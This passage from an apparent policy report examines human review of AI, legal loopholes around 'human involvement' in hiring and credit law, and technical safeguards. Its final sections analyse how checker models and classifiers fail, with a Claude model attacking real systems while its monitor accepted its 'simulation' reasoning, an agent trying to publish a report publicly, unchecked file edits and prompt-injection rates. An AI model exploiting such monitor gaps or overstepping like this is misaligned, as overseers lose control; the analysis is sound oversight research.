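A single experiment can't show how much its results depend on the task. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems studied, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision, as many review rules require.

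They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. A g of 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. On the tasks they studied, people with AI did better on average than people alone, with a g of 0.64. But they did worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, with a g of −0.23.

The outcome depended mainly on which of them was better to begin with. If people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). If the AI outperformed people, adding a person made its results worse (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same interface for different tasks:

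| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

In the bird task, people corrected many of the AI's errors and accepted much of its good advice, but in the hotel review task they overruled it too often when it was right. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust their own judgement.

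Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies, read them and extract the numbers. By October 2026 it covered 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few researchers had measured the AI by itself. The results also varied widely between experiments, and the human checks on the agents' work were small. Still, the same pattern appeared in an almost entirely different set of studies.

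These averages do not settle whether to keep a reviewer. Safety reviewers are there to stop the worst outputs, and average accuracy barely reflects whether they do. A reviewer who spoils ten good answers for every disaster prevented lowers average accuracy but may still be well worth having. The pooled results do undermine the simpler argument that two judgements are bound to be better than one. If the AI is better at the task than the reviewer, the reviewer needs some other advantage, such as facts the AI lacks.

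### Why reviewers miss errors

People miss AI errors partly because the errors are rare. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, and that a diligent reviewer stops 90% of the dangerous prompts and mistakenly stops 2% of the safe ones. Of 10,000 prompts, 10 are dangerous, and the reviewer catches 9. The reviewer also stops about 200 safe prompts, or 22 for every dangerous one caught, and would soon learn that stopping a prompt is nearly always a waste of time. The testers in Anthropic's trial had seen only harmless prompts before the dangerous one, so approving had always been the right answer. But rarity can't explain the heart-sound results. In that study the AI was wrong half the time in one block and always in the next, and most physicians still did not report a change.

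A heavy workload makes the problem worse. Anthropic says that developers face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day from permission prompts, often in the middle of other work. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), it called the result "approval fatigue", meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Each extra prompt therefore raises c in the formula but may lower d. Suppose a tool requests approval for a random third of its commands, which keeps its user at the early-session detection rate of 17%. It would stop 5.7% of dangerous commands. If it requested approval for every command and the user's detection rate fell to 5%, it would stop only 5%. Choosing the riskiest third instead of a random third would widen the difference.

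Reviewers also lack independent information. Someone who sees only what the AI saw, and reasons about it less well, has little to add. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw the same details about each applicant as the generic AI. Similarly, the text of a command in a permission prompt may not reveal whether the command is dangerous. Sending code to an online repository is routine if the repository is private but may be a serious leak if it is public. Anthropic improved its classifier partly by giving it this kind of context, which would presumably help a human reviewer too. But good information isn't enough, as the Greek teachers' marks show.

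Over a longer period, reviewers may lose the skill that review requires. A radiologist learns to recognise a doubtful scan by reading thousands of scans, and a programmer learns which commands are dangerous by running commands. If an AI takes over the work, experienced reviewers get less practice and new ones may never acquire the skill. Reviewers would then gradually catch a smaller share of errors, and the records would not show the decline. This is the least tested of the causes, and experiments that observe people for one short task cannot detect it. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that their pooled results do not establish how working with AI affects learning or the retention of skills. Regulators that rely on human review for decades still have reason to worry about this loss of skill.

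Finally, reviewers often gain nothing by overriding the system. A developer who stops a command loses time at once, while the harm it might have done is uncertain and may fall on someone else. A reviewer who overrides the AI and turns out to be wrong has to explain why, whereas one who agreed with it can share the blame. Reviewers may also put their employer's interests first. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, participants saw their role as representing their employer, and they put the company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. Only 13 people took part in the interviews, which show that the problem exists but not how common it is. More training would do little for such reviewers, because they may notice the discrimination and still let it pass.

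### When review works

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them for whole tasks, compared with 3% of single permission requests. A user may reject a plan without having found an error in it, because they prefer another approach, but users who reject this many plans are evidently reading them.

Anthropic did not test why the rates differ, but the causes above suggest some reasons. Users see far fewer plans than commands. Rejecting a bad plan saves them work, while refusing a single command mostly interrupts it. Users can also compare a plan with what they wanted. This makes plans more like the bird pictures than the hotel reviews, because the user has knowledge that the AI lacks.

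Approving a plan does not protect against what the agent does when the plan goes wrong. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude Code failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, which auto mode blocked. No reasonable plan would have included that step, so a person who had carefully approved the plan would not have expected it. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. That advice is consistent with the trial if such changes are few and the reviewer knows the infrastructure well, but the trial did not test this situation.

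Feedback seems to help too. A reviewer who never learns which decisions were wrong cannot learn when to distrust the system, and participants in the Joint Research Centre's study complained about this lack of feedback. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* is a reanalysis of the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Most of the studies gave participants little opportunity to learn from outcomes. Those that gave more opportunity tended to report better results from combining people with AI. Explanations of the AI's advice were associated with gains when participants also received feedback, and with losses when they did not. The studies also differ in other ways, so the evidence that feedback helps is tentative.

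If the pattern holds, it matters for rules like Article 14, which mentions interpreting a system's output but does not require anyone to tell reviewers how their past decisions turned out. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre's summary of its experiment, recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases. This is easy when the outcome is soon known, as when a program crashes, but much harder in hiring, because an employer never learns how rejected applicants would have performed.

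In a commentary on medical AI summarised by Duke Health's *Comment*, van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen list four conditions for effective oversight: reviewers must know the system, have time to assess its outputs, have the authority to challenge them and be able to intervene in practice. Each condition seems necessary, but the Greek teachers had the time, authority and means to correct the mark, and many still did not correct it fully. So an organisation that meets all four conditions still has to measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

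Review works best when the reviewer is better at the task than the AI, which is likely to become rarer as models improve. Reviewers will then add most where they have information the system lacks, or where the question is what someone wants. Under a rule that requires review of every output, people will increasingly have to check work they could not have done as well themselves.

### What an override rate can show

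Organisations can easily count how often reviewers overrule a system, but that number alone does not measure oversight. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic gave in March 2026. Given the trial, this is probably due in large part to inattention, but the approval rate cannot establish that by itself, because most commands are safe and a good reviewer should approve them.

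Suppose that 100 of 10,000 prompts are dangerous and that four reviewers each approve 97% of the total. All of them refuse 300 prompts, but not the same ones:

| How the reviewer behaves | Dangerous prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches everything, but is overcautious | 100 | 200 | 100% |
| Catches errors at about the rate of the trial's testers | 14 | 286 | 14% |
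| Refuses at random | 3 | 297 | 3% |
| Objects only to harmless commands that look odd | 0 | 300 | 0% |

If an audit finds that 5% of outputs are harmful, a reviewer who overrides only 3% must be missing some. But a reviewer who overrides 5% could be catching all of the harmful outputs or none of them.

A high override rate is no more reassuring, as Green argued. Professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment departed from the AI's clear recommendations nearly half the time, yet their choices still reflected the AI's discrimination. If a regulator set a minimum override rate, reviewers would also have a reason to reject good outputs to meet it.

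To learn more, someone has to compare the reviewer's decisions with the right answers. The researchers in Anthropic's trial knew the right answers because they had planted the dangerous commands themselves. A seeded-error test can also be used in ordinary work if everyone would agree on the right answer, as with a command that deletes a live database or a heart sound with a confirmed diagnosis. The test is harder to use for unfair hiring decisions because people dispute the right answer, as Laux and Ruschemeier describe.

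## Human involvement as a way out of the rules

Human review can also determine whether a rule applies. Many laws impose duties only when a machine makes a decision alone or nearly alone. An organisation can avoid those duties by adding a person to the process, which is often cheaper than complying. Cigna's doctors needed only about 100 hours to sign more than 300,000 denials. If review that brief exempts a decision from a law, the people affected lose the law's protection for almost no benefit.

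There is a reasonable case for basing rules on whether a human is involved. A score that a careful expert treats as one opinion among several is less dangerous than a system that rejects people by itself, and regulating both in the same way would be wasteful. But lawmakers have to define human involvement, and the organisation using the system is usually the first to judge whether its own process meets the definition.

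### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by researchers from Cornell University and the Data & Society Research Institute. The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. Employers that use this software must have an independent auditor test it every year, and they must publish the results and notify candidates.

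As in Laux and Ruschemeier's hiring example, the auditor calculates impact ratios, which divide each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. In American practice, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and still comply. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, has defined this phrase. A tool is covered if the employer does any of the following:

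- relies solely on the tool's score, ranking or other simplified output;
- gives that output more weight than any other criterion;
- uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person.

Two employers can use identical software and have different duties, because the test depends on how each organises its hiring. An applicant to both could be assessed with the same tool but have the protection of an audit at only one.

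The weighting test is also easy to pass on paper. Suppose an employer averages two scores out of 100, one from the tool and one from a recruiter. Neither outweighs the other, so the employer appears to be outside the law. But if the recruiter is short of time and gives everyone between 70 and 75, an applicant who is more than five points behind another on the tool's score can't overtake them. The tool then determines most of the ranking, even though it has only half the formal weight. An inspector could discover this from the individual scores, but not from the employer's description of its process.

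Some employers seem to overestimate how far human involvement exempts them from the law. *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024), from NYSSCPA, the state's society of accountants, quotes Ben Fichter, co-founder of a firm that audits hiring tools. He reported that many employers argue that their tool "doesn't entirely replace human decision-making" and so falls outside the law. The law's definition doesn't support that argument, because a tool can meet it by substantially assisting a recruiter without replacing anyone.

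### Why silence is not a violation

In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined applicant might. *Null Compliance* reports that 18 of the employers had published an audit report, 13 had posted a notice, and 11 had done both. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit report.

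The researchers do not conclude that the other 373 employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit might not use a hiring tool, or might use one and have decided, rightly or wrongly, that the law doesn't cover it. It might still be looking for an auditor, or be keeping an unfavourable audit private. Nobody outside the company can tell which explanation is true, and the researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance". They could count the employers that complied, but had no way to count those that should have complied and didn't.

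Of the 26 employers that replied to follow-up emails, 23 used their discretion to answer that the law did not apply to them. The law provides no formal way to challenge that answer.

The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the students searched only a few months after the law took effect, when auditing firms were still new to the work. Publication rates may differ in other industries or may have risen since. Unless every employer published, though, an employer's silence would still be hard to interpret.

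Of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that employers published, only nine were below 0.8. The researchers think it unlikely that almost every tool in use was that fair. In a companion study, people in the auditing industry reported that many tools on the market, possibly most, fall below 0.8, and some described clients who had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have a financial reason to withhold a bad audit. The maximum fines for one violation total $547,500 over a full year, while a low published ratio could help someone win a discrimination case worth far more.

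This way out of the rules may have done some good. One employer told the researchers that it used these tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. Others may have begun to give the software less weight, which is sensible if the software is biased. But outsiders can't tell whether an employer has changed how it hires or only how it describes its hiring.

The researchers would remove most of this discretion by tying the law to a tool's purpose. Any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking would need an audit, however the employer claims to use it. This would cover some tools that recruiters mostly ignore, but that seems a small drawback for a rule that outsiders can check.

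### What the city's own checks found

A regulator with access to employers' records could resolve some of the uncertainty. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called the department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective". The department relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline never reached it, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

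The department had also reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. If all 17 were real and included the one the department had found, the department caught at most 1 in 17. One company may account for several problems, so the figures don't show how many of the 32 broke the law. The Comptroller blamed the department's failure to use its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office.

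Reading published audits more carefully would still miss employers that published nothing because they considered themselves exempt. The department has accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and its commitments include interviews and demonstrations of the tools, according to DLA Piper. A demonstration could at least show an inspector what recruiters see and when, which would make it harder to pass off a decisive score as a minor one.

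### "Solely" automated decisions under the GDPR

European data protection law offered a similar way out long before New York's law did. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or similarly serious ones, as refusing a loan can. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

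In guidance finalised in 2018, European data protection authorities rejected the literal reading of "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR, which would let an organisation avoid the article by adding a token reviewer. Under the guidance, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, or by having an employee routinely apply a machine's output without influencing the result.

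That guidance dealt with a reviewer who does nothing, whereas the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), which the EU's Court of Justice decided in December 2023, involved a decision split between two companies. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to banks. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA for information about her score. SCHUFA said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. A bank in this position could reply that its own staff had decided, and that it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Each company could then hold the other responsible, and the applicant would not get an explanation from either.

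The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. Article 22 therefore still applies to the score even if a bank employee signs the refusal.

Under the judgment, the test is how much the score influences the decision rather than whether a person is involved. This test is harder to evade but also harder to apply, and the Court gave no figure for how strongly a lender must rely on a score. An override rate is more useful here than for judging the quality of oversight, because the test concerns whether the score determines the outcome, not whether the reviewer is right. If a bank's staff depart from a low score in 1% of cases, the score is clearly decisive. A high override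 rate is less conclusive, as the Joint Research Centre's experiment showed.

The European Commission proposed revising Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data and privacy law. This package is separate from the law that postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that the revision would move Article 22 away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. By March 2026, governments were discussing a draft without this structural change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

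The member states agreed their negotiating position on the package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They had yet to negotiate with the European Parliament, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The existing Article 22 applies until those negotiations produce a law.

### California and the United Kingdom

Some newer laws try to close this loophole by defining what the human must contribute. California's privacy regulator did this in rules it completed in 2025, which cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing and employment. Human involvement takes a business outside these rules only if the person knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision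 based on that analysis.

The condition about analysis is the most demanding. A reviewer who approves a batch of rejections without opening a file would not meet it, even with excellent training and full authority. The definition is close to the three components of "meaningful" input that Green found in earlier policies, but here those components determine whether the duties apply.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying that test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling (the automated evaluation of personal characteristics). The Act does not define "meaningful" further, but ministers can make regulations specifying cases that do or do not count as meaningful human involvement.

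California's list gives businesses more certainty and inspectors more to check. The British wording can cover arrangements that a list might miss, but it leaves more for regulators and courts to interpret. The UK has also made its rules less burdensome for the organisations they cover. It now allows most significant automated decisions as long as the organisation provides safeguards, such as a way to contest the decision, and keeps tighter restrictions mainly for sensitive data such as health records. An organisation that can lawfully automate a decision has less reason to pretend that a person made it, but more decisions may be made without any human involvement.

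Neither definition requires the reviewer to catch errors. The Greek teachers who only partly corrected a wrong mark knew how to read it, had the other relevant information and could change the mark. If they had also analysed the mark and that information before entering a mark, they would have satisfied California's conditions.

### The AI Act's four exemptions

Under the AI Act, by contrast, a system with a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or credit scoring, is normally high-risk whether or not a person reviews its output. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) bases classification on the system's intended purpose, which a reviewer doesn't change. Human oversight is one of the duties that come with the high-risk class, so a provider cannot take a system out of the class "simply by adding to it a requirement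 for human involvement".

Article 6(3) does offer a way out, based on the task the system performs. A system with a listed use is exempt if the provider intends it for at least one of these:

- A narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade the pupil wants to enter. Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" goes too far.
- Improving the result of work that a person has already completed, for instance by flagging contradictions in a finished report. A system that produces a substantially different result is replacing the work.
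- Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, such as an anomaly in a teacher's grading. The system must not replace or influence the completed assessment without proper human review.
- A preparatory task, such as finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim. A recommendation on the claim itself is more than preparation.

Human involvement can help a provider show that a system is limited to one of these tasks. It matters most in the exemption for detecting patterns, which allows the system's findings to lead to a changed decision after "proper" review. In the draft, this means a meaningful and comprehensive review that considers both what the original assessor took into account and what the system flagged. An official who reverses a decision only because the system flagged it has not carried out such a review.

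The Commission wants all four exemptions read narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. To qualify for any of them, a system must not materially influence the outcome of a decision. A system that profiles people can never be exempt, and splitting a system into parts that would each be exempt doesn't exempt it if the parts together influence the decision.

In one of the draft's examples, an AI system runs background checks on job applicants and sorts them into low, medium and high risk. A person formally reviews each case, but the review can be nominal, because employers may put aside the "high risk" applicants before anyone opens their files. The European Commission classes the system as high-risk because its output heavily influences who advances, and rules out an exemption because the system profiles the applicants. Under the draft, software for managing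 workers also stays high-risk if a manager formally makes the decision but relies significantly on the software's output.

The exemptions also have weaknesses. Once a system meets one of the four conditions, the provider doesn't have to assess separately whether it is dangerous. The provider also initially decides whether its system qualifies, although it must write down its reasons before selling the system and register it in an EU database. Authorities can ask for the written assessment, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

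Registration solves part of the problem that the New York researchers encountered. Employers, journalists and regulators can look up which providers have claimed an exemption and question doubtful claims. The database doesn't help with a provider that believes its product has no listed use, because it has nothing to register. Its absence from the database would be as hard to interpret as a New York employer's silence.

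The European Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. The compliance company Secure Privacy, in *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. The final guidelines will not be binding, but the authorities that supervise the market are likely to use them as a starting point.

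### A CV tool that sorts and one that ranks

Recruitment software shows where the draft puts the boundary, because similar products fall on either side of it:

| What the tool does | Class under the draft | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Organises the contents of CVs in a database that recruiters can search | Exempt | Limited function, no material effect on selection |
| Checks a lawyer's bar membership against the official register | Exempt | Returns a fact, "confirmed" or "not confirmed" |
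| Looks for inconsistencies in past hiring decisions, using anonymised data | Exempt | Concerns only completed human assessments |
| Labels applicants "high fit" or "low fit" | High-risk | Evaluates each applicant |
| Lists the top five applicants, whom recruiters may accept or reject | High-risk | The ranking is a primary input to the decision |

Suppose a hospital receives 1,000 applications for nursing jobs. With the sorting tool, a recruiter searches for applicants with a nursing licence and two years' experience, gets 180 names in order of application, and reads those CVs. The recruiter sets the criteria and makes every judgement about suitability. With the ranking tool, the recruiter reads the 50 top-ranked CVs and interviews the best 20.

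In the second case, the recruiter might reject many of the tool's suggestions and appear to exercise a lot of discretion. But the recruiter reviews only the top 50 applicants, or 5% of the total, and never sees a good nurse whom the tool wrongly placed 400th, so the recruiter's discretion can't correct that mistake. This is a strong argument for the Commission's position that a recruiter's discretion shouldn't change the ranking tool's class.

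The sorting tool can also harm applicants. If it fails to recognise a foreign nursing licence, the applicant won't appear in the recruiter's search. The effect is the same as a low ranking, although the tool hasn't judged the applicant's merit. The draft treats sorting qualifications into standard categories as preparation if the tool gives them no evaluative weight, so a tool with a high error rate could still be exempt.

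A small change to the product could also end its exemption. If the database began to show the "best matches" first, it would be ranking applicants, and the exemption would probably no longer apply. In a similar example about visa files, the European Commission allows a tool to convert and file documents and mark exact duplicates only if it doesn't rank the documents by value or hide any. The database's provider would have to reconsider the product's classification after adding a ranking, and a customer might not notice that anything important had changed.

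### Excluding high-risk uses on paper

A provider can also try to avoid the high-risk class by declaring that its product is not for high-risk uses. Because the class depends on a product's intended purpose, a sentence in the terms of service might seem to be enough. This option is tempting for providers of general-purpose assistants, which can rank CVs well even if nobody designed them to.

Under the European Commission's draft, prohibiting a high-risk use in the terms isn't enough if the provider's other material contradicts the prohibition. The intended purpose includes what the provider communicates in instructions, advertising, sales material and technical documents. If the terms forbid use in hiring but the website shows a manager using the system to shortlist applicants, the system counts as high-risk. A system also counts as high-risk if the provider presents it as suitable for almost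 anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, particularly where those uses are feasible and foreseeable.

This stops a provider from advertising a use while disclaiming it. A provider that clearly excludes hiring in all its material can still stay outside the high-risk class, even if its assistant would rank applicants whenever a customer asked. The draft calls for consistent documents but doesn't require the provider to block the use technically. An employer that then uses the assistant to rank applicants may take on the provider's duties, because it has changed the assistant's intended purpose. Some responsibility therefore remains, but it moves to the employer, which didn't build the assistant, probably can't examine the underlying model and may not know that it has become a provider.

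### AI-written text that a person has reviewed

Elsewhere in the AI Act, human review does remove a duty. Under Article 50(4), anyone who uses AI professionally to write or alter text must disclose this if they publish the text to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirm.

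The exemption makes sense for a newspaper whose editor checks an AI-drafted summary as carefully as a reporter's. The newspaper is answerable for mistakes, so readers have less need to know how the first draft was written. The exemption would make much less sense for a website that publishes hundreds of machine-written articles and has an employee approve them without checking them.

These guidelines, which are final, go further than most laws in describing what review must involve. A person with relevant knowledge must deliberately examine the substance of the text and check the facts. The European Commission does not count spelling and grammar checks, automated review, cursory approval or the mere existence of an editorial policy as review. The exemption lapses if an AI system makes a substantive change after the editor signs off. The publisher must also make it easy to find out who holds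 editorial responsibility and how to contact them. One example that does not qualify for the exemption is a site where a second AI system edits the articles and a human then corrects the grammar.

A publisher would struggle to meet this standard at high volume. An editor who approves 200 articles in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each, hardly enough to read a long article, let alone check its facts. The guidelines set no minimum time, but such figures would be good evidence that the approval was cursory.

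The exemption makes enforcement harder because it removes the label that would have prompted someone to check. An unlabelled article may have been written by a human, drafted by AI and properly reviewed, or drafted by AI and left unreviewed by a publisher that ignored the law. Readers cannot tell these apart, and neither can a regulator without the publisher's editing records. The guidelines let publishers rely on professional standards, or on an approved code of practice, to show that they reviewed the text. A publisher that expects an AI label to put readers off has a reason to claim the exemption, and outsiders who can see only the finished article are unlikely to detect a false claim.

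## Separate models and isolated environments

Human reviewers get tired, and organisations can use them to avoid legal duties. Some safeguards therefore rely on technical separation instead. A developer can divide a system into parts with narrow tasks, have a second model check the first, or run the system in an environment with no connection to the outside world. Each method creates a boundary, which constrains the system only if the harm has to cross it and something there can stop it.

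### Splitting a system into parts

Suppose a benefits office processes claims with four AI tools. The first turns claimants' documents into data fields, the second flags missing or mismatched entries, and the third looks up the rules for that type of claim. The fourth uses the flags and rules to file each claim under "standard" or "further checks". Individually, most of these sound like the clerical tasks that Article 6(3) exempts from the AI Act's high-risk class. Only the fourth comes close to making a judgement, and its provider could say that it merely files documents. Together, though, the tools determine who gets paid this month and who waits while an official investigates.

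Testing the tools separately would also make the pipeline look more accurate than it is. If each tool handles 95% of claims correctly and their errors are unrelated, all four handle only about 81% of claims correctly.

The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems address this by treating several AI systems as one if they form part of a larger system and their combined purpose or joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. A part that could have been exempt on its own then loses its exemption. The benefits office's four tools would be one high-risk system, and the duty of human oversight would apply to the result that claimants experience.

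The same principle covers AI agents that "coordinate and interact through linked actions", provided the actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. If one agent collects applicants' work histories, another summarises them and a third drafts interview invitations for a few of the applicants, the employer can't defend the arrangement by pointing out that no single agent ranks anyone.

A part can still be exempt if it is genuinely separable and neither structures nor feeds outputs that materially influence an individual case. A tool that scans closed files for the benefits office's archive would probably qualify. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, calls this a limited carve-out and concludes that modular design is not a way to avoid high-risk classification.

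The rule is easiest to apply when one company sells all the parts as a package. If the benefits office buys its tools from four vendors and connects them itself, no vendor intended the combination. An employer that uses a general assistant to rank applicants changes the assistant's purpose and can become its provider, but it is harder to say who is responsible when every tool keeps its stated purpose and only the connection is new. When an agent chooses its own tools, the combination may exist for a few minutes and leave no design document for an inspector.

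Splitting a system can also be a real safeguard. A component that reads claimants' documents but has no means of sending messages cannot leak those documents by itself. This works only if the link between components meets the three conditions that Anderson's 1972 study set for a reference monitor: all communication between the components passes through it, nobody can tamper with it, and it is small enough to analyse completely.

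The benefits pipeline could meet all three and still do harm. Suppose the last tool sends the official only "standard" or "further checks". An engineer could log every message, protect the link from tampering and analyse it in an afternoon, but one wrong message could delay a family's rent for months. A narrow link limits how much information gets through, but a lot can still depend on that information, so someone still has to test the final decisions.

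### When two checks miss the same things

A checker model adds a second judgement. Its value, like that of having two people verify a biometric match, depends on whether the two checks make the same mistakes. If their errors are independent, and one misses a share p of dangerous actions and the other a share q, together they miss only a share pq.

Errors often aren't independent, because some dangers are harder to recognise than others. Suppose that half of all dangerous commands are obvious and half are subtle, and that each of two checks misses 10% of the obvious ones and 50% of the subtle ones. Each check misses 30% overall, so multiplying predicts that 9% will get past both. In fact 1% of the obvious commands and 25% of the subtle ones do, an average of 13%. In general, the share that both checks miss is

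pq + cov

Here cov is the covariance between the two checks' chances of missing each command. It is positive when commands that are hard for one check tend to be hard for the other. In the example it is 0.04, and 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13.

Anthropic's trial of its auto mode classifier allows a test with real data, because the classifier and human testers judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands. The classifier blocked 937 and missed 116, while the testers refused 143. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused six that the classifier allowed. These counts are consistent, since 937 minus 800 and 143 minus 6 each give 137 commands stopped by both checks.

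| Outcome for the dangerous command | In the trial | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Both stopped it | 137 | 127 |
| Only the classifier stopped it | 800 | 810 |
| Only the tester stopped it | 6 | 16 |
| Neither stopped it | 110 | 100 |

Testers refused about 14% of all the commands, but only 5% of those that the classifier missed. As a backup to the classifier, they caught little more than a third of the commands they would have caught if their refusals had been independent of its errors. If every command was different, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a hundred trials. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, and repeats would make the result less certain.

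The errors probably overlap because some commands looked harmless to both the classifier and the testers who read them. Inattention probably doesn't explain the overlap, because a tester who approves everything without reading will miss easy and hard commands alike, which would leave the tester's errors independent of the classifier's.

Out of 1,000 dangerous commands, 864 would run with a person's review alone, 110 with the classifier alone, and 104 with both. Adding a person to the classifier would stop six more dangerous commands, but the person would have to answer a prompt for every command. Adding the classifier to a person's review is far more valuable, because it would stop 760 more.

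### What the checker reads

Two models can also share an error because one reads the other's explanation. Anthropic (2026) analysed incidents in which its Claude models had attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and used the records to check whether several kinds of monitor would have caught the behaviour. One kind, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, caught every incident except the most serious. In that incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was inside a simulation, and the monitor accepted that conclusion and so identified no real harm.

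Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the individual results that the model had received during the incident, without the preceding context. The copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. A separate monitor that read the model's reasoning had not noticed them. This is a single incident, but it suggests that a checker's independence depends on what it reads as well as on which model it is, which a rule requiring only a "separate" model would not address.

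A separate checker can still benefit from more context. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to insert synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information, such as a code repository's visibility. On a set of attacks Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Overall, the share of attacks missed fell from 12% to 7%. The added information came from the environment, whereas the monitor that missed the Mythos 5 incident had relied on the model's own interpretation.

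Measuring how much a checker helps also requires testing the same system without it. Trajectory Labs, another company that Anthropic hired, tested agents with hidden instructions planted in material they would read, such as web pages. It tried 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. But attacks on the latest Claude models without auto mode succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the classifier had almost no successful attacks left to prevent. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol better show how much a checker can add. Attacks on it succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's own automatic reviewer, a reduction of about two-thirds. OpenAI has since released a new version of that reviewer, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in the comparison.

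### Can a checker model be a reference monitor?

A separate classifier can block only the actions it checks. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an outside evaluation of auto mode, examined 253 actions that changed something, across 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or the level of risk was not. The classifier's miss rate was significantly higher than the 17% Anthropic had reported for real traffic, particularly because some file edits never went through the classifier. A more accurate classifier would not have caught those edits. Part of the difference may also be due to the ambiguous tasks, which are presumably harder than ordinary ones.

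Users' settings create other gaps. Many users set rules that approve commands in advance, and according to Anthropic, these rules still take effect before the classifier runs, although auto mode suspends the broadest ones. Users can also turn auto mode off. Allowing this is reasonable if the classifier exists to protect the user's own files, but a law meant to protect other people couldn't leave the choice to the user.

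Tampering is harder to rule out for a checker model than for ordinary code. Even if an agent can't alter the checker's software, it produces or fetches much of what the checker reads, and that material can affect the verdict. For example, the monitor that accepted Mythos 5's reasoning had not malfunctioned.

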